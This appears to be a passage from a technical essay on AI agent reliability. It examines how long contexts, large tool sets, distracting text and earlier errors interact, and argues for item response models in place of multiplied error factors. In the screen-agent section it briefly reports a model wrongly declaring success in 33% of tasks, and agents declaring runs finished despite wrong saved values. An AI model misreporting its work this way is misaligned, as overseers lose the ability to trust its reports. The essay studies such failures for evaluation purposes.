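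In an AI agent, a long context, a large set of tools, distracting text and earlier errors depend on one another even more than SPAR-H's factors do, because all of them consist at least partly of text in the same context. An evaluator who rated them as separate conditions and multiplied their effects to predict how often the agent fails could therefore count the same effect more than once.

### Tokens that count twice

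Adding tools lengthens the context, since the model has to read a description of each one. *NTILC* (2026) reports that context length grows linearly with the number of tools when the prompt lists them all. An evaluator who rates "many tools" and "long context" separately may therefore count the same tokens twice.

In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash found the right tool 98.4% of the time when it had ten to choose from and 88.2% of the time when it had 100. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 11.8%, a multiplier of 7.4 that already includes the effects of both the harder choice and the longer prompt. If the evaluator also doubled the estimate because the context was long, they would count the prompt's length twice and get 23.6% instead of the measured 11.8%.

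An experimenter could separate the effect of more tools from the effect of a longer prompt by padding a ten-tool prompt to the length of a 100-tool prompt with text that describes no tools. No published experiment seems to have done this. *LongFuncEval* (2025) treats large tool catalogues, long tool responses and long conversations as three distinct challenges, and its literature review found no systematic study of them. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites work in which adding tools that resemble the right one lowers accuracy. This suggests that confusion between tools causes some of the drop, but the added tools also make the prompt longer.

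In *InData* (2025), large models did better when they had all 100 tools than when they had only the tools each question required, and small models did worse, so the direction of the effect depends on the model. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) found a similar reversal in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Having tools helped a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) in four of six types of application and hurt a non-reasoning model in four. The non-reasoning model also wrongly declared success in 33% of tasks, compared with 22% for the reasoning model.

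Tool results cause the same overlap as tool descriptions. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) lengthened a single tool response from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens by merging in more records. Performance fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large. Each added record both lengthened the response and gave the model another wrong place to find an answer, so the result is not a multiplier for length alone.

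### Long tasks and long contexts

Conditions also occur together because hard tasks take more steps, which means more tool calls and a longer context. When the context fills up, the agent's software may summarise or delete earlier text. In records of ordinary use, a long context is therefore a sign of several other difficulties.

*Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) found that models that took more turns and wrote more tokens on a tool-use benchmark tended to be less accurate, and it attributes part of the loss to the extra text. The extra text may contribute, but failing can also lead a model to take more turns. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) provides better evidence because it experimentally varied how the agent managed its context. An agent that kept its full history used 2.68 times as many tokens as the best pruned version and completed fewer tasks. However, pruning removes old material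 as well as shortening the context, so this comparison cannot show whether the length or the old material did the harm.

Errors themselves lengthen the context, because the software usually adds a failed tool call and its error message to it. Suppose that, without earlier errors, an agent fails at 1% of early steps and 2% of late steps, and that earlier errors triple the late rate to 6%. If half of all long runs contain errors, late steps fail 4% of the time on average. An evaluator who compares late steps with early ones will find a multiplier of 4 for length. Applying the multiplier of 3 for earlier errors as well gives 12% for a run that contains them, when the true figure is 6%. The same mistake occurs when an analyst multiplies a marginal multiplier for short time by a multiplier for the stress that short time causes.

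### Whether length alone does harm

Researchers disagree about how much context length alone harms performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) inserted up to 30,000 masked tokens, which the model could not read, between the relevant text and the question. Performance still dropped by at least 7.9% for both Llama-3 and Mistral.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that masking leaves a long gap in the numbering of positions, which models never meet in training. Liu hid a four-digit code for a keyword in a longer text and asked five small open models to find it. The length of the text and the position of the code stayed fixed while the surrounding material changed. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, except that the last row covers 8,000 to 32,000:

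| Surrounding text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neutral text that the model can read | 96–99% |
| The same text, masked | 48–54% |
| Statements in the same format as the right one | 11–21% |

Liu's objection is convincing for this task. If length caused the harm, the readable neutral text should have been at least as harmful as the masked text.

Statements that gave a different code for the same keyword caused most of the drop in accuracy. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% without such a statement and between 25% and 52% with one or more, depending on the model. Longer texts contained more of these statements, with an average of 3.2 at 2,048 tokens and 50.5 at 32,768. An evaluator who saw only that accuracy fell as these texts grew would blame length for errors that the contradictions caused.

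*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) holds the number of distracting statements at 50 and varies how many are near-copies of the correct statement. Accuracy was 100% with no near-copies, 67% with one and 33% with two. The sample was small, apparently 15 attempts for each number of near-copies. The error rate without near-copies was zero, so no multiplier on it can produce the later error rates. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that a Qwen2.5 model did worse as distractors became denser in a context of fixed length.

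Length can still matter in other tasks. Liu found that about 4,000 tokens of blank padding lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MMLU from 59% to 36%, while neutral text of the same length lowered it only to 57.5%. Order matters too. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) shuffled the statements of several maths problems together without adding any, and average accuracy across five open models fell from 89.5% to 55.1%. The same context length can therefore have different effects, so an evaluator has to specify what fills it. Gupta and colleagues also varied distractors, secondary tasks and missing details, but mostly one at a time, and they note that most other work does the same.

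### Length crossed with misleading passages

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) is the most complete study to vary context length and distraction together. Four models answered questions from four collections, and each question came with one passage that contained the answer. The rest of the context mixed easier filler with "hard" passages, which were on topic but did not contain the answer. The total length ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens and the share of hard passages from 0% to 100%, with 200 questions for each combination.

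The table gives error rates for one collection, Natural Questions, where the filler was a few simple sentences repeated. "Long" means 128,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and "hard" means hard passages replace all the filler. The sum and the product come from the first three columns of figures.

| Model | Neither | Long only | Hard only | Sum predicts | Product predicts | Long and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
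| Llama-3.2-1B | 24% | 44.5% | 42.5% | 63% | 79% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 13% | 17.5% | 19.5% | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5% | 32% | 26% | 42.5% | 54% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7% | 8.5% | 12% | 13.5% | 15% | 22.5% |

In all 16 pairings of a model with a collection, the joint error rate was higher than the sum, and in 13 it was also higher than the product. Irrelevant but plausible text therefore appears to do much more harm in a long context.

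Much of this interaction comes from how the experiment defines distraction. A 4,000-token context fits about 30 hard passages and a 128,000-token context fits about 1,000, so "all hard" is a far more severe condition in the long context. Comparing a short context full of hard passages with a long context in which they make up 3% keeps their number roughly constant. The joint error rate for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions then falls from 38% to 22%, which is within sampling error of both predictions.

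After the same adjustment, the joint rate exceeds the product in seven of the 16 pairings and exceeds the sum in ten. The average excess over the sum falls from 18 percentage points to 3.5, and nearly all of the remainder comes from Qwen2.5-7B. In the other three models, the joint rate for a fixed number of misleading passages and a longer context was about equal to the sum.

The choice of filler text also affects the measured interaction. When Gao and colleagues used random Wikipedia passages instead of repeated sentences, the joint rate exceeded the product in only five of 15 pairings and the sum in nine (leaving out one pairing with an implausible figure). Random passages already distract the weaker models. On one collection, Llama-3.2-1B failed 70.5% of the time in a long context of random passages and 68.5% when all the passages were hard. As with the pilots' dial readings, the size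 of an interaction depends on which condition is used as the baseline.

An evaluator cannot assume that the effect of distraction is proportional to its amount. In a long context, making 10% of the passages hard raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on Natural Questions from 13% to 27.5%, and making all of them hard raised it to 38%. For the 10% case, HEART's formula for applying a tenth of the full multiplier would predict an error rate of only 15.5%.

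### Errors that make later errors likelier

Agents need a counterpart to THERP's formulas for dependence between actions. If an agent has a 0.99 probability of completing each step correctly and the steps are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the error rate per step stays constant.

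Sinha and colleagues had the model look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. They gave it the list and told it which number to add at each turn, so it had nothing to plan. They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early error therefore could not by itself make every later turn count as wrong, yet accuracy per turn still declined.

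To separate the effects of length and earlier errors, researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a set share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline after an error-free history would be due to length, and any further decline after a history with errors would be due to the errors. They found both effects. The largest models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect after an error-free history but did worse as the share of errors rose.

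The experimenters inserted the errors, so the task was equally difficult whatever the history contained. Shared bad conditions, which can make one crew fail twice, therefore cannot explain this result.

The Qwen3 models did not show the effect with reasoning switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers. But not all newer models avoid the effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that mistakes in the context reduced the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding.

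In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested which part of a failed tool call leads a model to repeat it. In six small models, adding a failed call and its error message to the context raised the probability of choosing that call again, out of four options, from 0.06 to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained, so the models were mostly copying text already in the context. Deleting the failed attempt did not solve the problem, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

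Such dependence makes retries less useful than they appear. Gumaan describes work by Yang (2026), who fitted a model to results on a software benchmark and estimated that the error rate was 7.1 times higher when a failed attempt was still in the context. Assuming that retries were independent overstated the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

Some evidence also points the other way. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5% of errors of other types. Experience within a task may help, as it does for people. But an agent that recovers once has probably met a type of error it can easily fix, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

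### When the record and the facts disagree

An agent's mistake can remain in a database or a file after someone has removed it from the context. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied this with a 2 × 2 experiment on a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They then chose whether the change was actually there and, independently, whether the system's reply to the agent had reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over from that point. The figures are the shares of tasks that failed, pooled over the two models:

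| | Reply reports failure | Reply reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent | 55% | 72% |
| Change present | 62% | 51% |

If the top left cell is the ordinary condition, a false report of success multiplies failures by 1.31, and the presence of the change, with a false report of failure, multiplies them by 1.13. For the bottom right cell, the product of these effects predicts a failure rate of 81% and the sum predicts 79%. The actual rate of 51% is the lowest of the four, because the reply is true there. Using odds would not help, since each condition raises or lowers the failure rate depending on the other. An evaluator would do better to replace both conditions with a single one, whether the record matches the facts. (The two replies also differed in content, as only the failure reply stated explicitly that no data had changed.)

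On a second benchmark, Pakhomov and colleagues started from 319 states in which an agent had saved a wrong value. The next model got 51% of the remaining targets right when given an empty note, and 66% when the note identified the error and gave the correct value. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Removing errors from the context may help in a task like Sinha and colleagues' running total, where nothing exists outside the conversation, but here it also removed the evidence that the saved value needed fixing.

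### Rerunning agents and testing crews

Nuclear researchers cannot run experiments like these, because they cannot return a control-room crew to the moment after a mistake and give it a different memory of what happened. Pakhomov and colleagues restored their 319 states exactly and ran 2,552 continuations from them. Gao and colleagues' tables represent up to 460,000 answers, whereas Park and colleagues' simulator experiment had 36 runs.

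Thousands of runs of one model are more like repeated tests of one crew than a sample of many crews. They can estimate that model's error rate very precisely but provide little information about another model's. Human reliability analysts can also still use old data to some extent, because people respond to stress and time pressure much as they did when THERP appeared in 1983. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues warn that their results describe current models and might change with further training.

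Some length effects seem to have faded already. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested two recent models on questions about large networks of facts. As the context grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The type of distracting text also made little difference. Length could still reduce accuracy, because a real drop of 11 points could fail to reach significance in a modest sample, and the shortest context was already longer than any that Gao and colleagues used. But applying a multiplier from Llama-3.1-8B to these models would be a mistake.

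The direction of an interaction may persist across more model changes than its size does. Pakhomov and colleagues repeated their 2 × 2 experiment with six more models, and the reply's effect depended on the state of the database in seven of the eight models tested, at the 95% level. The test itself should stay useful longer than the results, because an evaluator can keep the frozen states, questions and filler text and rerun the important combinations whenever the model changes.

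Experiments of this kind don't measure how often the conditions coincide in actual use. Pakhomov and colleagues took their 319 states from a set of runs in which agents declared 1,074 runs finished, and 393 of these contained a wrong value that the system had confirmed as saved. On the benchmark of everyday apps, all 72 successful changes the researchers checked were in the database, so they had to create the disagreement themselves. To estimate an average failure rate, an evaluator would have to combine the experimental error rates with frequencies from the particular system's logs.

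## Item response models as an alternative to multiplying factors

An evaluator who cannot test every combination of conditions has to predict the failure rates of the untested ones. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for scoring exams, can do this without a fixed table of multipliers. It uses many individual successes and failures to estimate how hard each task is and how much each condition adds to the difficulty.

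### Ability, difficulty and conditions

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker one ability and each question one difficulty:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

If ability equals difficulty, the test-taker succeeds half the time. The chance of success rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 95% when it is three units above. The evaluator can't observe either quantity directly, so they estimate both by finding the values that make the recorded answers most likely. A question that even strong test-takers miss therefore gets a high estimated difficulty. In tests of AI, the test-taker is usually an AI model and the question is a task.

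The two-parameter model also lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong AI models from weak ones:

log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

With a discrimination of 1, the probability of success rises from 27% for an AI model one unit below the difficulty to 73% for one that is one unit above. With a discrimination of 2, it rises from 12% to 88%.

Neither version explains why a task is hard. Explanatory item response models do, by writing the difficulty as a sum:

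difficulty = difficulty of the plain task + effect of a long context + effect of many tools + interaction

The last term applies only when both conditions are present. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) traces the approach to Fischer's 1973 work, which built up a question's difficulty from the mental operations it required. It also points out a weakness in the approach, which is that experts choose the list of operations, so the explanation misses any they leave out.

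Without the interaction term, each condition adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of error and so multiplies the odds by a fixed number, as in the SPAR-H correction. SPAR-H's developers took each multiplier from a separate source, whereas an evaluator using an item response model estimates all the effects together from records that show which conditions were present in each attempt.

Estimating the factors' effects together prevents one kind of double counting. In the invented population of crews, separate comparisons gave multipliers of 14.1 each for short time and stress, but a logistic model with both conditions gives an odds multiplier of about 5 for each. The model has to fit the errors of crews who are short of time but calm, so its multiplier for short time can't include harm caused by stress. If nobody recorded the stress, the multiplier for short time is about 14 again.

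### Three conditions tested one at a time

Suppose an AI agent fails at 5% of its tasks in ordinary conditions. It fails at 15% with a long context, 15% with many similar tools and 20% with a vague instruction. Nobody has tested all three conditions together. The usual rules give these predictions:

| Rule | Calculation | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | 5% × 3 × 3 × 4 | 180% |
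| Product of odds | 0.0526 × 3.35 × 3.35 × 4.75 = odds of 2.81 | 74% |
| Sum of increases | 5% + 10% + 10% + 15% | 40% |

Multiplying the factors gives an impossible probability, and the other two predictions differ by 34 percentage points. The rules differ this much because failures are common, as they often are in tests of AI models.

Even when conditions multiply the odds of error, the prediction depends on how much tasks vary in difficulty. The 74% assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the ordinary 5% is an average over two kinds of task: 10% of the tasks have an error rate of 41%, and the other 90% have an error rate of 1%. A condition must then multiply every task's odds of error by about 7.8 to raise the average to 15%, or by about 13.7 to raise it to 20%. The three conditions together multiply the odds by about 830, and the predicted average is 90%.

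The averages in the single tests are the same in both versions. But in the second, one condition alone brings the hard tasks close to certain failure, so the average rises slowly and understates what the condition does to each task. An evaluator can't tell from the averages alone which version applies, but with the result of each task can fit an item response model, predict each task separately and then average the predictions.

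Only a test under all three conditions together can show whether any of these figures is right, and a rough test takes few runs. Suppose the evaluator runs the agent once on each of 20 randomly chosen tasks under those conditions. At a true failure rate of 40%, 12 or more runs would fail only 6% of the time, and at a true rate of 74%, 11 or fewer would fail only 5% of the time. Distinguishing a 74% rate from a 90% rate would take about 50 tasks.

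If the measured rate were 55%, the evaluator could correct the estimate for this combination by adding an interaction term that multiplies the pooled odds by 0.43, lowering them from 2.81 to 1.22. One new measurement would not show which conditions interact, because any of the three pairs or the triple could be responsible. Predicting the rate for a long context with many tools would need another test.

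### Many prompts and few answers

An early application to AI used the Rasch model to save on testing. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, wanted to know how an AI model's accuracy varies over a hundred or more prompt templates without running every question under every template. They analysed one AI model at a time and put the template in the test-taker's place:

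log-odds of a correct answer = quality of the template − difficulty of the question

If 200 answers on a typical MMLU subject are spread over 100 templates, each template gets two answers. A plain average of two answers can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it depends on whether the template happened to get easy questions. The Rasch model adjusts for each question's difficulty, using answers to the same question under other templates. In an explanatory version of the model, Polo and colleagues also described each template by features such as dashes and colons, so that each template's estimate also draws on results from templates with similar features.

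They compared the methods with complete results from three benchmarks, including 15 open models that had answered MMLU under 100 templates. Even the basic Rasch version estimated the spread of accuracies much better than plain averaging, and the versions with template features or numerical summaries of the text did best overall. On MMLU, the method needed about as many answers as two ordinary single-prompt evaluations. Estimates for the best and worst templates usually needed more data than estimates for the typical one.

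This success is limited. The formula has no interaction between template and question, so it assumes that a template that helps with one question helps with all of them. Errors from that assumption can cancel out in an average over questions, which is what Polo and colleagues wanted to estimate. They also could not carry a template's quality over from one AI model to another, because they found no templates that worked consistently better across the 15 models. When they gave a judge model 100 templates, some raised the scores of all four AI models it was grading, but the ranking of the four still changed with 36% of the templates.

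### Success against task length

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, uses a related model to track how AI agents improve. It has software engineers carry out a set of tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve for each AI model:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and its appendix describes it as an inversion of item response theory. METR uses the time humans take to complete a task as a proxy for its difficulty, instead of inferring difficulty from the answers. An AI model's time horizon is the human time at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

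The slope *b* acts as a multiplier for task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) states that METR's results imply that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a quarter as long as those at which they succeed half the time. Halving the length twice therefore raises the odds of success from 1 to 4, so each doubling of length doubles the odds of failure.

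Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether one number can describe the effect of task length. They refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models in four ways. The first two used straight lines, with either a separate slope for each AI model or one slope for all. The third replaced the line with a flexible curve shared by all the AI models. The fourth was an explanatory item response model, in which a task's difficulty was the sum of such a curve, an effect for its family of similar tasks, and a residual specific to the task. To compare the versions, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families, fitted each version to the rest, and predicted the results for the families set aside.

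Both versions with a flexible curve predicted better than the shared straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where estimated difficulty hardly changes with length. If each doubling of length doubled the odds of failure, going from 3 minutes to 30 would multiply those odds by ten. Most of the improvement in prediction came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, for which the straight line is most misleading.

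Separate slopes allow length to harm some AI models more than others, which is an interaction between length and AI model. The version with a single slope predicted better on 11 of the 12 measures. This supports treating the effect of length as common to these AI models, but it doesn't prove that the slopes are equal. Estimating 26 slopes adds noise, so a single slope can predict better even if the true slopes differ somewhat.

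### Reasoning effort and scaffolds

Evaluators can also put the conditions of use into the formula. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present the UK AI Security Institute's method for analysing evaluations. One of their examples concerns reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much an AI model works through a problem before it answers. They used 11,650 attempts by four AI models at the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and wrote

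log-odds of success = AI model + difficulty level + (effect of effort × amount of effort) + task

The effect of effort has a separate value for each AI model at each of three difficulty levels, so the formula already includes the interactions. This leaves many values to estimate from about ten attempts per task. Luettgau and colleagues therefore assume that values of the same kind, such as the effects of individual tasks, come from a common distribution, which pulls poorly measured values towards the average. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also pulls a real exception towards the average if there is little data on it.

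Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, study scaffolds, the software that gives an AI model its tools and turns its output into actions. They fitted statistical models to 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, covering 54 AI models (counting each reasoning setting separately) and 13 scaffolds. The statistical models had terms for the task, the AI model, the scaffold and the interaction between each pair of these. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes the general form, a many-facet Rasch model, which includes ability, difficulty and other influences on the result.

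If scaffolds affected every AI model equally, changing the scaffold would shift all the scores but not the ranking. Hardy and colleagues measured how closely the rankings under two scaffolds agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web. By their formula, 0.15 means that the part of performance specific to one scaffold varied five to six times as much as the part both scaffolds shared. The 0.15 estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58, but a single multiplier for a scaffold would not be much use on a benchmark like this.

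The effect of a scaffold also depended on the task. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the AI model. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks the agent fails without changing the average error rate, in which case its multiplier would be 1.

They checked their estimates of ability against rankings on four benchmarks they had left out. The rank correlation averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the scores. Each comparison used only 6 to 20 AI models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the ability estimates did better on all four benchmarks.

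### One ability, independent answers and equal effects

A Rasch model with condition effects but no interactions makes three assumptions that these results call into question. One is that a single ability describes each AI model. Suppose one AI model solves 90% of mathematics tasks and 50% of coding tasks, and another does the reverse. If the tasks are otherwise equally hard, the Rasch model gives both the same ability and predicts that each will solve about 70% of either kind. Hardy and colleagues found that a ranking from one benchmark has a projected reliability of only about 0.44 as a guide to performance across agent tasks, and that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raises it to 0.75. Much of the difference between AI models is evidently specific to the benchmark. If a long context strains one ability and a large set of tools strains another, the effect of each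 condition will depend on which ability an AI model lacks.

Another assumption is local independence, which means that once ability and difficulty are known, one answer doesn't help predict the next. This is the counterpart of zero dependence between actions. Repeated runs violate local independence badly. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by AI model and task, and calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of the groups would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Luettgau and colleagues saw the same pattern in GAIA, where the AI models mostly passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt.

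Treating repeated runs of a task as independent understates the uncertainty in the estimated effects. Both groups of researchers use a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of success for each combination of AI model and task vary around the predicted value. This accounts for dependence between repeated runs of a whole task, but not between the steps within a run, where Sinha and colleagues showed that an earlier error can make a later one more likely. An evaluator who treats steps as separate questions has to condition each step's chance of success on the earlier errors.

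For multipliers, the most important assumption is that a condition shifts the log-odds equally for every AI model. Suppose two AI models each fail 10% of the time, and a new prompt format raises the first one's error rate to 20% but leaves the second's at 10%. The true odds multipliers are 2.25 and 1. Fitted to equal numbers of attempts, an item response model without an interaction term gives about 1.6 for both, which is too low for the first and wrongly implies that the format harms the second. Adding an interaction between format and AI model fixes the estimates by giving each AI model its own format effect, but the evaluator then needs data on every AI model under both formats, as in a direct test.

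The two-parameter model can contain interactions without an interaction term, because a condition's effect on the odds of error depends on the task's discrimination. If a condition raises every task's difficulty by 1.1 units, it multiplies the odds of error by 3 on a task with a discrimination of 1 and by 9 on a task with a discrimination of 2.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) tests whether effects were equal across nine AI models that rated texts for hate speech on ten items. Of the 90 interactions between an item and an AI model, 30 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce four or five at the usual 5% level. Reversing the order of the questions significantly changed the severity of four AI models, which were the four weakest on a general index of capability. This suggests that order affects weaker AI models more, but establishing that would require comparing the sizes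 of the effects directly, because an effect can miss significance in one AI model and still be nearly as large as a significant effect in another.

### Conditions that never vary apart

No formula can separate the effects of two conditions that always occur together. Suppose that every prompt with many tools in the records is also long, and that such prompts have nine times the odds of error. Odds multipliers of 9 for tools and 1 for length fit the records perfectly, but so do 1 and 9, or 3 and 3. A Bayesian model with the same prior for both conditions will give estimates near 3 and 3, much as Takao and colleagues' adjustment gives two perfectly correlated factors √5 each. This even split comes from the prior, but it will appear in the output beside effects that the data determined. The split does no harm if future prompts with many tools are also long. For a short prompt with many tools,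 the correct multiplier could be anything from 1 to 9, or outside that range.

Real evaluations have gaps of this kind. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems that is one of Hardy and colleagues' benchmarks, 13 AI models and two scaffolds made only 14 pairings, so just one AI model ran with both scaffolds. Nearly all of the benchmark's own evidence about changing the scaffold depends on that AI model. Hardy and colleagues partly compensate by linking the benchmarks through the AI models and scaffolds they share, but they warn that prior assumptions cannot replace missing connections in the data. In the GAIA example, Luettgau and colleagues tested two of their four AI models only without reasoning. Their formula includes an effect of effort for those two, but the runs contain no information about it.

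Running the missing combinations, such as a padded prompt with only ten tools, would separate the effects better than any reanalysis of old results.

### Rare failures

Most of the data behind these models come from tasks that AI models fail fairly often, so extending the curve to rare failures is risky. If each doubling of task length doubles the odds of failure, an AI model with a time horizon of ten hours should fail 20% of the time at tasks of two and a half hours and 0.1% of the time at tasks of 36 seconds. If 1% of attempts also fail for a reason unrelated to length, such as a website that doesn't load, the error rate at two and a half hours rises from 20% to 20.8%, a difference that few evaluations would detect, but the rate at 36 seconds rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

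An evaluator could add a minimum error rate to the formula, but would need data from very easy tasks to estimate it. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than one in 1,000, the evaluator would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. The curve may also bend for very long tasks. METR's tasks take people up to 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same line to continue beyond that.
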